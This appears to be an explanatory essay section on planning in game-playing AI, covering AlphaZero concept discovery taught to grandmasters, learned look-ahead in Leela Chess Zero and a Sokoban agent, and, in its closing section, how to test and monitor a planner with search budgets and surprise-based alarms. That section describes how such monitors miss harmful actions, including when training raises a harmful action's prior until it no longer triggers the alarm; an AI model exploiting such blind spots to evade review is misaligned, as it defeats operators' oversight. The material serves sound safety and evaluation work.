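A plan can be explicable without being predictable. If a driver has five equally good routes, none of them will seem strange, but a passenger can't tell in advance which one the driver will take. A good plan can also be inexplicable to an observer who lacks some information. For example, a warehouse robot may take a long detour to avoid a blocked corridor that a worker doesn't know about. The designers could make the robot prefer plans that fit the worker's model, but this may rule out the best plan. They could also have the robot tell the worker about the corridor, which would change what the worker expects.

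Many spectators could not predict AlphaGo's move 37 or, at first, explain it, although they knew that AlphaGo was trying to win. Restricting the program to moves that spectators could explain would have prevented move 37. An alternative to such a restriction is to teach people why these moves work.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked, then tested whether four grandmasters could learn them from examples.

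They represented each idea, or concept, as a direction in the network's internal activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines in the same search tree. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest total size, Σ|vᵢ|, that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations on the preferred and inferior lines. Minimizing the total size pushes most of the vector's components to zero, which helps remove irrelevant information.

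The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI agent learn to play similar positions and if it contained information characteristic of AlphaZero's games but not of human ones. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compared activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmaster games. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games had more independent dimensions, so the researchers looked for new concepts there. The number of dimensions only roughly indicates the number of concepts.

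In one example, most players would capture with a rook and continue attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received 36 to 48 puzzles each.

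| Grandmaster | Score before teaching | Score after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the group solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 afterward, and the fourth player solved just one more. The study had no untaught comparison group, so it is unknown how much the players would have improved through practice alone.

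The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero, not whether they became stronger players. Schut and colleagues chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, without requiring the network's prior to disagree with its search, so some of the moves may have had high priors. The results suggest that experts can learn to find some moves that initially puzzle them, but the study did not measure this for low-prior moves in particular.

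Testing the grandmasters on new positions was a stricter test than asking them to explain moves they had already seen. People who know that a move came from a superhuman program can usually think of a reason for it, even if the move was a mistake. If a reason also helps them find the program's moves in other positions, it is more likely to be one that affects how the program plays.

AlphaZero's knowledge also overlaps with human knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the trained network's activations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. This overlap gives teachers some familiar ideas to start from. Schut and colleagues report in the 2025 version of their study that the new concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles.

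### Look-ahead inside a network

In AlphaZero, researchers can compare the network's policy prior with the move selected by search. Some networks appear to process future moves within their own computation, and researchers can't make the same comparison there.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. The network processes each square separately and passes information between squares. Altering its activations on the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose. Some components carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, and others carried it the other way. A probe, a small model trained to read the activations, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions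 where Leela finds a single best line.

The evidence that the network uses the information comes from altering its activations, since the probe shows only that the information is present. Jenner and colleagues selected difficult tactical puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, so their results do not indicate how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though how it does so varies greatly with the position.

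Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck by pushing one into a corner. The agent had no built-in world model or search procedure, but the researchers could still read from its activations where it planned to move itself and the boxes. Altering those plans changed what it did. The agent also benefited from extra computation before acting, as a planner would.

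A policy prior can therefore include some planning, even though it comes from a single pass through the network. If that planning contains an error, a move may get a low probability because of the error rather than because the move was rare in training.

Look-ahead inside a network can also conflict with its other tendencies. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses by Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed or had worked normally and been overridden. Its subtitle states the conclusion, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead." This resembles a short tree search that keeps to its prior, except that the network has no visit counts to reveal the conflict. Someone who saw only the final probabilities could not tell whether look-ahead had missed the winning move or had found it and been overridden.

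### Testing and monitoring a planner

Testing a policy network without search does not show how the agent will act with search. Suppose the network gives a harmful action a probability of one in ten thousand. A tester who draws 1,000 actions from the network has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the search gives that action the highest value and has time to explore it, the full agent may take it every time. The network alone can also fail where the full agent does not. For example, the passing trick beat KataGo only when KataGo searched little or not at all.

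Designers therefore need to specify and test the search budget. In the earlier two-move example, the agent played the likely move after 15,000 simulations and the unlikely one after 25,000. If its limit is ten seconds, it will play the likely move on a computer that runs 1,500 simulations per second and the unlikely one on a computer that runs 2,500. Faster hardware can change the agent's behavior without any change to its code or network. The specification should also include the final-move rule, the exploration settings and any verifier. Testers need to cover the range of budgets the agent may use, because a longer search is not always safer.

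Operators can also record how unlikely each chosen action was under the policy prior and review the most extreme cases. The raw probability is a poor alarm, because an action may have a low probability simply because there are many reasonable alternatives. One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* proposed a measure of calibration that can correct for this:

−log P(a) − H(P),

where P(a) is the probability of the chosen action and H(P) is the average of −log P over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. If 250 moves are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.4%, but the measure is zero whichever one the agent chooses. If one of two moves has a probability of 0.9999 and the agent chooses the other, the measure is about 9.2.

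Even a good alarm can produce mostly false warnings when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions, 100 of them harmful, and the alarm catches 60 of the harmful ones, misses 40, and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers will receive about 10,000 warnings, only 0.6% of which concern harmful decisions. Raising the threshold would reduce false warnings, but the alarm could then miss more harmful decisions.

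The meaning of a warning about an unlikely choice depends on what the prior predicts, such as human moves in AlphaGo or the choices of earlier searches in AlphaZero. For long answers from a language model, the warning would have to be based on how rare the type of answer is, not how rare the exact wording is.

A reviewer who only asks whether a flagged move looks sensible may reject a brilliant one. A longer search or an independent evaluation is a better check, and an exact checker is better still where one exists. Actions that cannot be undone have to be checked before the agent takes them.

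The alarm will also miss errors that the prior and the search share, as when KataGo's network rated a doomed group as safe. If AlphaZero's search repeatedly chooses a harmful action that its objective fails to penalize, training raises the action's prior until the action no longer triggers the alarm. Operators can avoid this second problem by also comparing the agent's choices with a fixed copy of an earlier prior or with a separate forecast of human behavior.
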